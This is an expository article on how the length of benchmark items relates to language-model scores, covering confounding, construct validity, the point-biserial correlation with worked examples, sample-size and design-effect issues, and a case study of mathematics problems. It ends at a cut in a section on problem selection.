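# Input length and benchmark scores for language models: measuring the correlation, interpreting it and controlling for it

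## How the length of a text can distort a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the whole collection and usually publish one number, the share of correct answers. People care about that number because it stands for an ability that nobody can observe directly, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls a "phenomenon". The paper treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

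The length of a benchmark question often correlates with whether models answer it correctly. Models sometimes do worse on longer questions and sometimes do better. The correlation may come from a weakness in the model, from the questions or from the scoring, and the correlation alone does not show which.

An item is one question or task, with its text and its graded result. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this a "task" and each attempt at it a trial; developers run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. The pass rate is the share of items, or of attempts, graded correct. The grader is the rule, program, person or model that scores an answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings, with some using several methods. A longer answer can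 earn a higher score for its length when a judge reads the whole answer, but not when a rule only compares one letter with another.

Length also needs a unit, and models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rough guide for English is four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. Other languages can have different ratios, so a translated item may have more tokens than the original without having more characters.

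### Which text is long

Input length is the amount of text a model receives for an item, including any document that comes with the question. Option length is the length of each answer choice in a multiple-choice item, and it usually matters in comparison with the other choices. Option lengths may reveal the right answer to a ten-word question if that answer is twice as long as the wrong ones, but they can't do so for a 300-word question with four equally short options.

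Reference-solution length is the length of the worked solution that the item's author wrote and the model never sees. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, counted the words in the statement and reference solution of 607 mathematics problems, and found that models failed more often as either count rose. They take solution length as a rough proxy for the reasoning a problem demands. The proxy is rough because many problems have several valid solutions of different lengths, and some authors write out more steps than others.

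Answer length is the amount of text the model writes in reply, including any reasoning before the final answer. It can differ greatly from input length. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which introduces a set of research-level mathematics problems, compares 86 problems from each of five datasets, chosen so that the statements had matching lengths, with a median of 100 tokens in every set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an average of 21,439 tokens for a research-level problem, 16.6 times as many as for a problem from the comparison set NuminaMath. A finding about one kind of length therefore does not necessarily apply to another.

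### Three explanations of a correlation

If a model fails more often on the longer items of a benchmark, length itself may be the cause. The added text may make the model fail even though the problem stays the same. For example, a model might divide 84 by 7 correctly, but get it wrong when ten pages of weather reports come before the question.

Longer items may also differ from shorter ones in content. A scheduling puzzle with twelve constraints takes more words than one with three, and it would be harder however it was worded. Extra content can instead make an item easier, as when a description of a patient includes the test result that gives away the diagnosis.

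The scoring method itself may also depend on length. If a judge awards a point for every relevant remark and long questions draw long answers, answers to long questions will score higher even when they are no better.

These explanations can be tested with different interventions. Padding an item with needless text without changing the problem tests whether length itself matters. Changing the problem at constant length tests the effect of content, and giving the same answers to a different grader tests the effect of scoring. All three effects can operate at once, and one experiment seldom tests them all. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, makes the same point about shortcuts in general. It combines several manipulations (removing the video, removing the question, shuffling the options) because each controls for only some of the confounding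 variables.

Without an intervention, length and content are hard to separate because they tend to increase together. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied MMLU, a widely used benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects. They estimated the difficulty of each item from the responses of 1,000 models and then tried to predict that difficulty from the text. One of their measures, the number of distinct reasoning operations in a question, correlated with the number of tokens at 0.985, which makes the two almost the same variable. A measure of depth, the longest weighted chain of such operations, correlated with length at only 0.580, so it is easier to separate from length.

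In this study, word count alone explained 0.6% of the variance in question difficulty across MMLU, while subject explained 13.5%. Word count explained a little over 1% both within the science and mathematics subjects and within the remaining subjects, so pooling the two groups hid part of an already weak relation. MMLU is one benchmark of exam-style questions, and length could well matter more on benchmarks where it varies more.

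### When length is a confounder

Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people interpreting mathematical evaluations should consider length as a potential confounder. A confounder is a variable related to both things being compared, which can make them look related or unequal when they are not.

Benchmarks are most commonly used to rank models against each other. If two models answer identical items, the length of the text is the same for both. Long items may have lowered both scores, but a correlation between length and correctness across the items does not by itself make the ranking unfair.

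A simple model makes the condition explicit. Let the expected score of model *m* on an item of length *L* be *a*ₘ + *b*ₘ*L*, where *b*ₘ is the model's length slope, the change in its expected score for each added unit of length. (Scores cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a straight line is only an approximation.) Over a set of items with mean length *L̄*, the gap between the models is

(*a*_A − *a*_B) + (*b*_A − *b*_B)*L̄*.

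If the slopes are equal, the second term is zero and item length doesn't affect the gap. Otherwise the gap depends on the lengths in the set, and changing the mix of lengths can reverse the ranking. Statisticians call this an interaction rather than confounding. The ranking is correct for the benchmark's mix of lengths and misleads only when applied to a different mix. Cabrera and colleagues found broadly similar slopes on their problems, though for only five models.

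Length is a confounder in the strict sense when text length differs between the sets of items being compared. Suppose a model passes 80% of short items and 50% of long ones, in algebra and geometry alike. If 80% of the algebra items are short but only 20% of the geometry items are, the model scores 74% in algebra and 56% in geometry. The model is equally good at both subjects at any given length, but the 18-point gap looks like a weakness in geometry. Length can distort comparisons between subsets, languages or whole benchmarks in the same way, so *ResearchMath-14K* matched statement lengths before comparing the difficulty of its problems with that of others.

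If geometry problems are long because geometry needs more conditions, however, comparing only items of equal length removes part of what makes geometry hard. It may also leave an unrepresentative set of short geometry problems. The same correction may not suit every topic. Paquin and Jain found that a higher density of named entities went with greater difficulty in science and mathematics items, but had practically no relation to difficulty in other items. The relation between length and difficulty could also vary by topic.

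Which variable is the confounder also depends on what is being asked. If the question is whether length causes failure, the difficulty of the content is the confounder.

### Whether reading long text belongs to the test

In testing, a construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from anything else. Bean and colleagues describe the aim as measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Whether a length effect is a fault therefore depends on whether coping with long text is part of the construct.

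A mathematics test probably shouldn't measure how well a model handles long problem statements. If a model solves a problem stated in 40 words but fails the same problem stated in 400, the failure is little evidence of weak mathematics, and a developer who responds by training the model on more mathematics may be fixing the wrong thing. Engineers and scientists do have to pick their problems out of longer text, so a model that fails on wordy statements seems less useful to them. That is a reason to test a broader ability and describe the test that way.

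A test of document work should count the effect of length in its score. A model that notices two contradictory clauses on one page but misses them when they are 170 pages apart is worse at reviewing contracts than a model that catches them in both cases. Adjusting the score for length would hide this weakness, which a law firm needs to know about.

Many benchmarks fall between these two cases. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each contributes. They also advise testing separately for any required skill that a benchmark's makers do not intend to measure, then adjusting the scores. To do this, the makers must have decided what they intend to measure, yet only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports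 claims about the intended ability.

A grader's response to length itself is harder to defend under either answer, and the usual checks can miss it. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated language models grading 120 requests by learners of English on a scale from 0 to 5. Kishore gave the simulated models, but not the simulated human raters, a preference for longer answers. Repeated runs still agreed closely with each other, and the combined model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human ones. The bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between model and human scores on answer length, which gave 0.23 points per standard deviation. Because the example was simulated, it doesn't show how common such a bias is. The direction of the bias may also vary. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found that duplicating large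 passages of an answer lowered the average score from a grader based on a language model, contrary to earlier results with other kinds of automated grader.

### Surface features that predict the answers

Length is one of many surface features that can help a model predict the right answer without the ability being tested. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such features in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by training simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from each item's single words, word pairs and readability statistics. These classifiers cannot do legal or spatial reasoning, so any success must come from regularities in the wording.

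They measured success with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance: κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed accuracy and *P*ₑ the accuracy of random guessing. With two equally common answers, a κ of 0.2 means 60% correct and a κ of 0.6 means 80%. κ exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those, which covered corporate lobbying and spatial inference.

It is unclear whether language models use these regularities. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on the items their classifiers got right and on the items the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifiers got right, but the statistical evidence was moderate, and those items may have been easier. The researchers call the findings inconclusive.

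Later work has made the problem look larger. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) studied HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. When they removed the passage and left only the endings, an average of 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. They released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, which limits differences in ending length more tightly and leaves out the items that most of their models could solve from the endings alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU where guessing yields 10%, it scored 41%. Without that training, the same model scored 23%, so the 41% measures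 how well right and wrong options can be told apart, not how much models ordinarily rely on those differences.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question does not always reveal a flaw in the item, though. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the odd one out, but often the models tried to reconstruct the missing question. On a school science benchmark, the reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% when it did not. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, builds on this distinction by flagging a shortcut only if models solve the item from the options alone and infer a question that differs from the real one.

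Length may be a small part of what helps a model guess the correct option without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 four-option items from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Always choosing the longest option scored 0.278, barely above the 0.250 expected from guessing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.383 without seeing the questions. After Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could reliably guess, Haiku scored 0.204 on the rest. GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, still scored 0.515 on those remaining items without seeing the questions.

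## Calculating the point-biserial correlation between length and correctness

The point-biserial correlation measures how closely a variable with two values, such as correct and incorrect, goes together with a variable that has many, such as length. For one model's results on one benchmark, the formula is

*r*_pb = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s*) × √(*pq*).

*M*₁ is the mean length of the items the model got right, and *M*₀ is the mean length of those it got wrong. *p* is the pass rate, and *q* = 1 − *p* is the failure rate. *s* is the population standard deviation of length over all *n* items, which divides by *n* rather than *n* − 1. A negative correlation means that the failed items were longer on average.

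Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) prove in *smartcor* that the point-biserial correlation is Pearson's correlation with right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The covariance between length and result is *pq*(*M*₁ − *M*₀), and the standard deviation of the coded results is √(*pq*). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the formula above, so any software that computes Pearson's correlation also computes *r*_pb.

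Examiners use the same statistic to check whether a question separates strong students from weak ones, by correlating students' results on that question with their scores on the whole test. *A preliminary comparison of bellringer performance across three visual modalities* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted a question in an anatomy examination with 140 students as successful if the correlation exceeded 0.30. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats language models as the students and correlates their results on each MMLU question with their scores on all the others. The correlation reached 0.84 for one question but was near zero or negative for others, because some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that no question should have a negative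 correlation if the benchmark measures a single ability in the way a standard test model assumes, so a negative value is a reason to look for a fault in the question.

Examiners calculate the point-biserial correlation with each test taker as a data point, and they treat a high value as good. When the correlation is between length and correctness, each data point is an item, and the examiners' threshold of 0.30 has no meaning.

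### A worked example with ten items

Suppose a model answers ten items of the following lengths.

| Length (words) | 50 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The six correct items have 880 words in total, so *M*₁ = 146.7. The four incorrect ones have 1,370, so *M*₀ = 342.5. The mean of all ten is 225 words, the squared deviations from it add up to 262,050, and *s* = √26,205 = 161.9. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, √(*pq*) = 0.490. Then

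*r*_pb = ((146.7 − 342.5)/161.9) × 0.490 = −0.59.

A common mistake is to use the sample standard deviation, 170.6, which many programs return by default. This gives a correlation of −0.56 here, though the discrepancy becomes negligible in large benchmarks.

An extra 50 words may affect a 50-word item more than a 500-word one. Taking the logarithm of length allows for this by turning equal ratios of length into equal differences. The mean natural logarithm is 4.819 for the correct items and 5.674 for the incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.728, and the correlation becomes −0.58. Using the logarithm hardly changes the correlation for these ten items, but it can change it a lot when a few items are far longer than the rest.

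### Significance and sample size

To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, convert it to a *t* statistic:

*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2)/√(1 − *r*²).

For the ten items, *t* = −2.08 with 8 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. If length and correctness were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. Bonett (2020), in *Point-biserial correlation*, gives the formula for converting *t* back to the correlation, *r* = *t*/√(*t*² + df), where df is the degrees of freedom. Readers can therefore calculate the correlation from a paper that reports only a *t*-test of length.

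A confidence interval conveys the uncertainty better. Fisher's transformation, the usual method for Pearson's correlation, gives an interval from −0.89 to 0.06 for the ten items. Tate's 1954 large-sample formula for the variance of *r*_pb gives a standard error of 0.19 and an interval from −0.96 to −0.22. That interval excludes zero although the *t*-test doesn't reject a correlation of zero, so the formula understates the uncertainty with ten items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that similar error bars are unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

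The number of items needed to detect a true correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = (2.80/*z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 783 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 (80% power). It needs 194 items for a correlation of 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. With the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the test can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.22 or more, so a non-significant result on a benchmark this small is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. MMLU has 14,042 items, which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.024. Length would then account for less than 0.1% of the variance in results, so a significant correlation on a benchmark this large may be of no practical interest.

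### Dependence on the pass rate

*r*_pb usually can't reach 1 or −1. It is furthest from zero when the model passes every item below some length and fails every item above it. Even then, lengths vary among the passed items and among the failed items, while the results within each group are identical. If length is normally distributed, the largest possible absolute value is φ(*z*)/√(*pq*), where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions*, which extends the calculation to other distributions, traces this formula to Karl Pearson in 1909. At a 50% pass rate the formula gives 0.399/0.5 = 0.798, and at 90% it gives 0.1755/0.3 = 0.585.

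Reference works disagree about whether the maximum of *r*_pb is about 0.8 or 1. Bonett explains that the lower figure applies when a cut-off has split a normally distributed variable in two, and that *r*_pb otherwise ranges from −1 to 1. For a benchmark, the possible range depends on the distribution of lengths. If half the items have 50 words and half have 5,000, and a model passes all the short ones and none of the long ones, *r*_pb is −1.

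The pass rate also affects values of *r*_pb far below the ceiling. Suppose the mean lengths of passed and failed items differ by half a within-group standard deviation at every pass rate. The next table gives the absolute value of the resulting *r*_pb and the number of items needed to detect it with 80% power. The ceiling in the second column assumes normally distributed lengths.

| Pass rate | Largest possible *r*_pb | *r*_pb for a difference of half a standard deviation | Items needed |
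|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 75% | 0.734 | 0.21 | 170 |
| 90% | 0.585 | 0.15 | 350 |
| 95% | 0.473 | 0.11 | 670 |
| 99% | 0.268 | 0.05 | 3,200 |

A weak model with *r*_pb = −0.24 and a strong one with −0.15 may therefore have the same difference in length between passed and failed items. Likewise, when successive models raise the score on a benchmark from 50% to 95%, a falling correlation doesn't show that newer models are less affected by length. Converting a correlation to a difference in length can be just as misleading. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* shows that a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of 0.52 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size, but 1.18 when they split 95 to 5.

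To correct for this, *Maximal correlation between normal and dichotomous variables* (1986) recommends judging a correlation against its ceiling instead of against 1. Dividing by the ceiling gives the biserial correlation, which turns an *r*_pb of −0.20 into −0.25 at a 50% pass rate and −0.34 at 90%. It estimates the correlation between length and a continuous, normally distributed quality that the grader has split into pass and fail. That assumption is reasonable if a judge scores answers from 0 to 100 and counts 70 as a pass, but less so for multiple-choice answers.

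### Skewed lengths, outliers, curves and narrow ranges

Benchmark lengths are often skewed, with many short items and a few very long ones. The ceiling on the correlation's magnitude then depends on which items fail as well as how many. If lengths are exponentially distributed, so that items become steadily less common as length increases, the ceiling at a 50% pass rate is 0.69. At 90%, the same paper's formula gives −0.77 if the failures are the longest tenth of the items, but only +0.32 if they are the shortest tenth. A weak model that passes only the shortest tenth can't have a correlation more negative than −0.32. A strong model can easily have a stronger correlation than a weak one on such a benchmark, which is one more reason not to compare raw values across models.

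A single outlier can distort *r*_pb more than skew does. If the longest of the ten items had 6,000 words instead of 600, and the model still failed it, *r*_pb would weaken from −0.59 to −0.43, even though the item still fits the pattern of longer items failing. This happens because the extreme length increases *s* by a larger factor than it increases the difference between the means. If the model passed that item, *r*_pb would be +0.19. Taking the logarithm of length limits the effect. With the 6,000-word failure, the correlation with log length is −0.56.

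*r*_pb also measures only the linear part of the relationship between length and correctness. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items at each of three lengths, 50, 150 and 250 words, with pass rates of 50%, 90% and 50%. Perhaps the short items leave out something the model needs and the long ones surround it with too much other text. The correlation is exactly zero, even though the pass rate is 40 percentage points higher at the middle length. Replacing the lengths with their logarithms or ranks doesn't reliably fix this. Plotting the pass rate in several length bands reveals the pattern and takes little effort.

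The range of lengths in the benchmark matters too. If *b* is the length slope per word, taken from the best-fitting straight line, then

*r*_pb = *bs*/√(*pq*).

If a model passes 70% of items and its pass rate falls by 10 percentage points for every extra 100 words, *r*_pb is −0.33 on a benchmark where lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words. It would be −0.07 if the developers had kept only items of similar length, with a standard deviation of 30 words. The model is equally sensitive to length in both cases, but detecting the effect would take about 70 items in the first and about 1,800 in the second.

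Psychologists have a similar problem when they study only the applicants who passed a selection test, and they have formulas that correct for it. Tran's *Robustness of Two Formulas to Correct Pearson Correlation for Restriction of Range* compares two of them in simulations with non-normal data. These formulas correct towards a wider population, and for benchmark items it's rarely clear what that population would be. Reporting the slope and the spread of lengths alongside *r*_pb seems safer.

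### Other statistics for the same data

Spearman's correlation replaces each length with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. For the ten items it is −0.57, and it stays at −0.57 if the failed 600-word item grows to 6,000 words. It suits skewed lengths and relationships that consistently rise or fall but don't follow a straight line. It still depends on the pass rate, however. With many items and no tied lengths, its maximum magnitude is √(3*pq*), or 0.87 at a 50% pass rate and 0.52 at 90%.

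The Mann-Whitney test uses the same ranks but measures how often a failed item is longer than a passed one. The ten items make 24 pairs of one pass and one failure. The failed item is longer in 20 of them and the passed item in 4. The rank-biserial correlation is the difference between these shares, 20/24 − 4/24 = 0.67, or −0.67 with the sign used here. It can reach 1 or −1 at any pass rate, so it is better for comparing weak and strong models. With many items, multiplying it by √(3*pq*) gives almost exactly Spearman's correlation.

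An ordinary *t*-test of the difference in mean length is equivalent to testing *r*_pb against zero, so it gives the same p-value. Its advantage is that it expresses the difference as a number of words (the failed items were 196 words longer on average). Welch's version allows the two groups to have different spreads. *KAIO* (2025), a benchmark of difficult Korean questions, used Welch's test for answer length rather than input length, and for most models found no detectable difference between right and wrong answers. The exception was GPT-5, whose correct answers averaged 8,807 tokens and incorrect ones 5,532, a Cohen's *d* (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.59. The formula *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 1/(*pq*)) converts this to a correlation of about 0.28 if half the answers were correct, but 0.17 if a tenth were.

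Logistic regression models the pass rate *p* at length *L* with the equation ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β*L*, which keeps the predicted pass rate between 0 and 1. For the ten items, β is −1.09 per 100 words, so each extra 100 words multiplies the odds of success by about 0.34. The fitted pass rate is 85% at 100 words and 39% at 300. This is the most useful form for predicting results at another length, and it can easily be extended to adjust for topic or other variables.

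| Method | Result for the ten items | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| *r*_pb, or ordinary *t*-test | −0.59; *t* = −2.08 | 0.07 |
| *r*_pb with log length | −0.58 | 0.08 |
| Welch's *t*-test | *t* = −1.78 | 0.15 |
| Spearman's correlation, or exact Mann-Whitney test | −0.57; 20 of 24 pairs | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | odds × 0.34 per 100 words | 0.14 |

All the methods give the same direction, and none gives a result that is significant at the 5% level. Their p-values differ by a factor of two, so an analyst who tries them all and reports only the smallest p-value will overstate the evidence. It's better to choose the method before looking at the results.

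### Partial credit and repeated attempts

If a grader gives partial credit, the score has more than two values and *r*_pb no longer applies. Pearson's or Spearman's correlation between length and score can be used instead. Converting the scores to passes and failures first would discard information and make the result depend on the threshold chosen, because the threshold sets the pass rate.

Ten attempts at each of 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations, because attempts at the same item share its difficulty and length. A correlation of −0.15 gives *t* = −1.5 with 100 items, which is not significant at the 5% level, but *t* = −4.8 if an analyst counts every attempt separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the attempts at each question and calculating standard errors from those averages. An analyst can do the same here by correlating each item's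 length with its pass rate.

Averaging several attempts per question also changes the size of the correlation. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the randomness of a single attempt adds another 1/6. Averaging *K* attempts per question reduces the second part to 1/(6*K*) but leaves the covariance with length unchanged. A correlation of −0.20 from single attempts would become about −0.28 with four attempts per question and approach −0.35 with very many, while the length slope would stay the same. Two studies of the same model and questions can therefore report quite different correlations only because one ran more attempts.

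### Several models on the same items

Results from different models on the same items are not independent either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

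Suppose five models all have a negative correlation with length. If length had no effect, this would happen by chance 1 time in 32 for independent models, but about half the time for models that all fail the same items. Agreement among many models may therefore provide little more evidence than one model's result, and any peculiarity of the longer items will show up in every model's results.

The design effect measures how much correlation between results on the same item reduces the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the average number of results per item and ρ is that correlation. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts from eight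 models under three conditions. With ρ = 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the study's published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

The correction applies in full to a length correlation, because an item has the same length for every model. If 15 models answer 500 items and ρ is 0.3, the 7,500 results are equivalent to about 1,440 independent results. Adding models can't raise that figure above 500/0.3, or about 1,670, so going higher requires more items. Items that share a document cause the same problem, since they also share most of their length. In DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times larger.

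However, shared difficulty makes comparisons between models more precise, because subtracting one model's score on an item from another's cancels it out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The test statistic for differences between the models was 4.45 when the analysis accounted for which question each answer belonged to, and 2.90 when it didn't. Similarly, we can test whether one model is more sensitive to length than another by regressing the difference between their scores on each item on length. The resulting slope is the difference between the two models' length slopes, which determines whether the mix of lengths affects a ranking.

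The simplest way to get an overall correlation across models is to average the models' scores on each item and correlate the averages with length. A second method is to bootstrap by item, recalculating the result on many random resamples of whole items with all their answers, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. A third is a mixed-effects model with a separate term for each item's difficulty, which Cabrera and colleagues used for their mathematics problems. When scores are only 0 or 1, Mandujano Reyes advises checking a linear version of such a model against a logistic one or a rank test.

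### Pooling two topics

Even a precise correlation can come entirely from the way a benchmark combines its topics. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items on each of two topics. Items on the first topic have 40 or 60 words, and the model answers 90% of them correctly at either length. Items on the second have 240 or 260 words, and the model answers 50% of them correctly at either length.

| Topic | Length (words) | Items | Correct |
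|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| First | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Second | 240 | 50 | 25 |
| Second | 260 | 50 | 25 |

Within each topic the correlation is exactly zero. In the pooled data the 140 correct items have a mean length of 121.4 words and the 60 incorrect ones 216.7, while *s* is 100.5 and √(*pq*) is 0.458. The pooled *r*_pb is −0.43, with *t* = −6.8. This correlation is real, so no significance test would show that it reflects the difference between the topics, which may have nothing to do with length.

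A real length effect might also produce zero correlations within topics, though, because the two lengths within a topic differ by only 20 words. If length alone caused the whole 40-point gap between the topics, and its effect were linear, 20 extra words would lower the model's score by 4 points. That is two items out of 50, less than the standard error of the comparison. Separating the effect of length from that of topic would require long items on the first topic and short ones on the second, and no statistical adjustment for topic can replace them.

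Pooling can also hide correlations that differ between groups. *The Granularity Gap* reports a Spearman correlation of +0.178 between response length and flattery score across 1,200 responses. Within individual prompt categories, the correlation ranged from +0.548, where users appealed to authority, to −0.163, where they fished for praise and the most flattering replies were short and effusive.

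## Mathematics problems: longer statements, more failures

The correlation between statement length and failure in Cabrera and colleagues' 607 mathematics problems is real but hard to interpret. Every answer is a whole number, so the grader can't give extra credit for a long answer. The two main remaining explanations are that long statements may themselves cause failures, or that the problems that take more words to state may be harder.

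### Design of the study

A team of experts, including mathematics researchers and medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote the problems between November 2025 and January 2026. Each problem needed at least three reasoning steps. In the published example, a carpenter wants a rectangle with whole-number sides, an area of *m*¹⁹ and a certain relation between the sides. The solver must add up the values of *m* from 1 to 30 for which no such rectangle exists. The statement is about 60 words long, and the solution is several hundred.

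Five models each attempted every problem five times. The outcome is the failure fraction, the share of a model's five attempts at a problem that gave a wrong answer. Each problem's mean failure is the average of this fraction over the five models, so it is based on 25 attempts. GPT 5 failed on 41.6% of its attempts and GPT 4.1 on 86.0%, while GPT OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed on about 70%.

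Newer models would probably fail less often. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), and only one remained unsolved after a new generation of models tried them in September. A correlation with length depends on the pass rate, so the figures for these five models may not hold for current ones.

### The size of the correlation

Spearman's correlation between the number of words in a problem and its mean failure was 0.28. It would be −0.28 if the outcome were correct answers instead of failure. Squaring it gives 0.078, so length accounts for roughly 8% of the variance in the problems' failure ranks. With 607 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.35, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Correlating length with single attempts instead of averages over 25 would have given a weaker correlation.

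Cabrera and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects regression to the 3,035 failure fractions, one for each model on each problem:

*x*ᵢₘ = β₀ + β₁*L*ᵢ + *u*ₘ + *v*ₘ*L*ᵢ + εᵢₘ.

Here *x*ᵢₘ is the failure fraction of model *m* on problem *i*, and *L*ᵢ is the natural logarithm of one plus the problem's word count. β₁ is the average slope, *u*ₘ and *v*ₘ let each model have its own intercept and slope, and εᵢₘ is the remaining error. The estimate of β₁ was 0.118, with a standard error of 0.037. Doubling the word count adds about 0.693 to *L*ᵢ, so it is associated with a rise in the failure fraction of 0.118 × 0.693, or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 points.

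This relation is modest, but stronger than the one Paquin and Jain found between word count and difficulty in MMLU. The two studies measured difficulty differently, so the comparison is rough.

### Reference-solution length as a proxy for difficulty

The length of the reference solution had a slightly stronger relation to failure. The Spearman correlation was 0.32 and the slope was 0.137 (standard error 0.026), which means the failure rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points with each doubling in solution length.

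The models never see the reference solution, so its length can't make a problem harder to read. Its length must correlate with something else that makes models fail, most obviously the amount of work the problem needs. The correlation between statement length and failure could arise the same way, because a problem with more conditions often takes more words to state and more steps to solve.

Competition problems offer some support for using solution length as a proxy for difficulty. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *HARP*, collected 5,409 problems from US mathematics contests and graded them on six levels, following expert guidance on how hard each contest is. The human-written solutions were longer at the higher levels. The proxy is noisy, though, because a problem can have several solutions. Problems in the main part of the collection had 2.14 different solutions on average, and one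 had 14. In the study of 607 problems, each problem's author also wrote its solution, so a wordy author may have lengthened both.

Regressing failure on both statement length and solution length would show whether statement length still predicts failure among problems with equally long solutions. Cabrera and colleagues fitted the two lengths separately and didn't report how strongly they correlate with each other. If that correlation were 0.5, the partial correlation between statement length and failure, controlling for solution length, would be about 0.15. It would reach zero only if the two lengths correlated at 0.875. Even a clearly positive partial correlation wouldn't prove that long statements cause failures, because solution length is an imperfect measure of difficulty and adjusting for it leaves some confounding.

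The study has no independent measure of difficulty. The authors labelled each problem as high-school, undergraduate or graduate level, but an olympiad problem that needs only school mathematics can be harder than a routine graduate exercise. Difficulty ratings from a language model could be a worse measure. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model labelled questions for data science courses, and both the questions and their answer options grew longer from easy to medium to hard. Adjusting for labels like these would mostly adjust for length.

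Human difficulty ratings have a different weakness, since problems that are hard for people may not be hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) reports a discrepancy between a standard human difficulty scale for competition problems and language models' results. Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from the results of other models, but they need a large and varied set of models. In the same paper, estimates from 11 models, all from the Qwen series, correlated poorly with both human ratings and the accuracy of the full set of models.

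### Selecting problems that models fail

Before accepting a problem, the team tried it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking. They rejected or revised any that the models solved. This selection could have weakened or strengthened the correlation with length.

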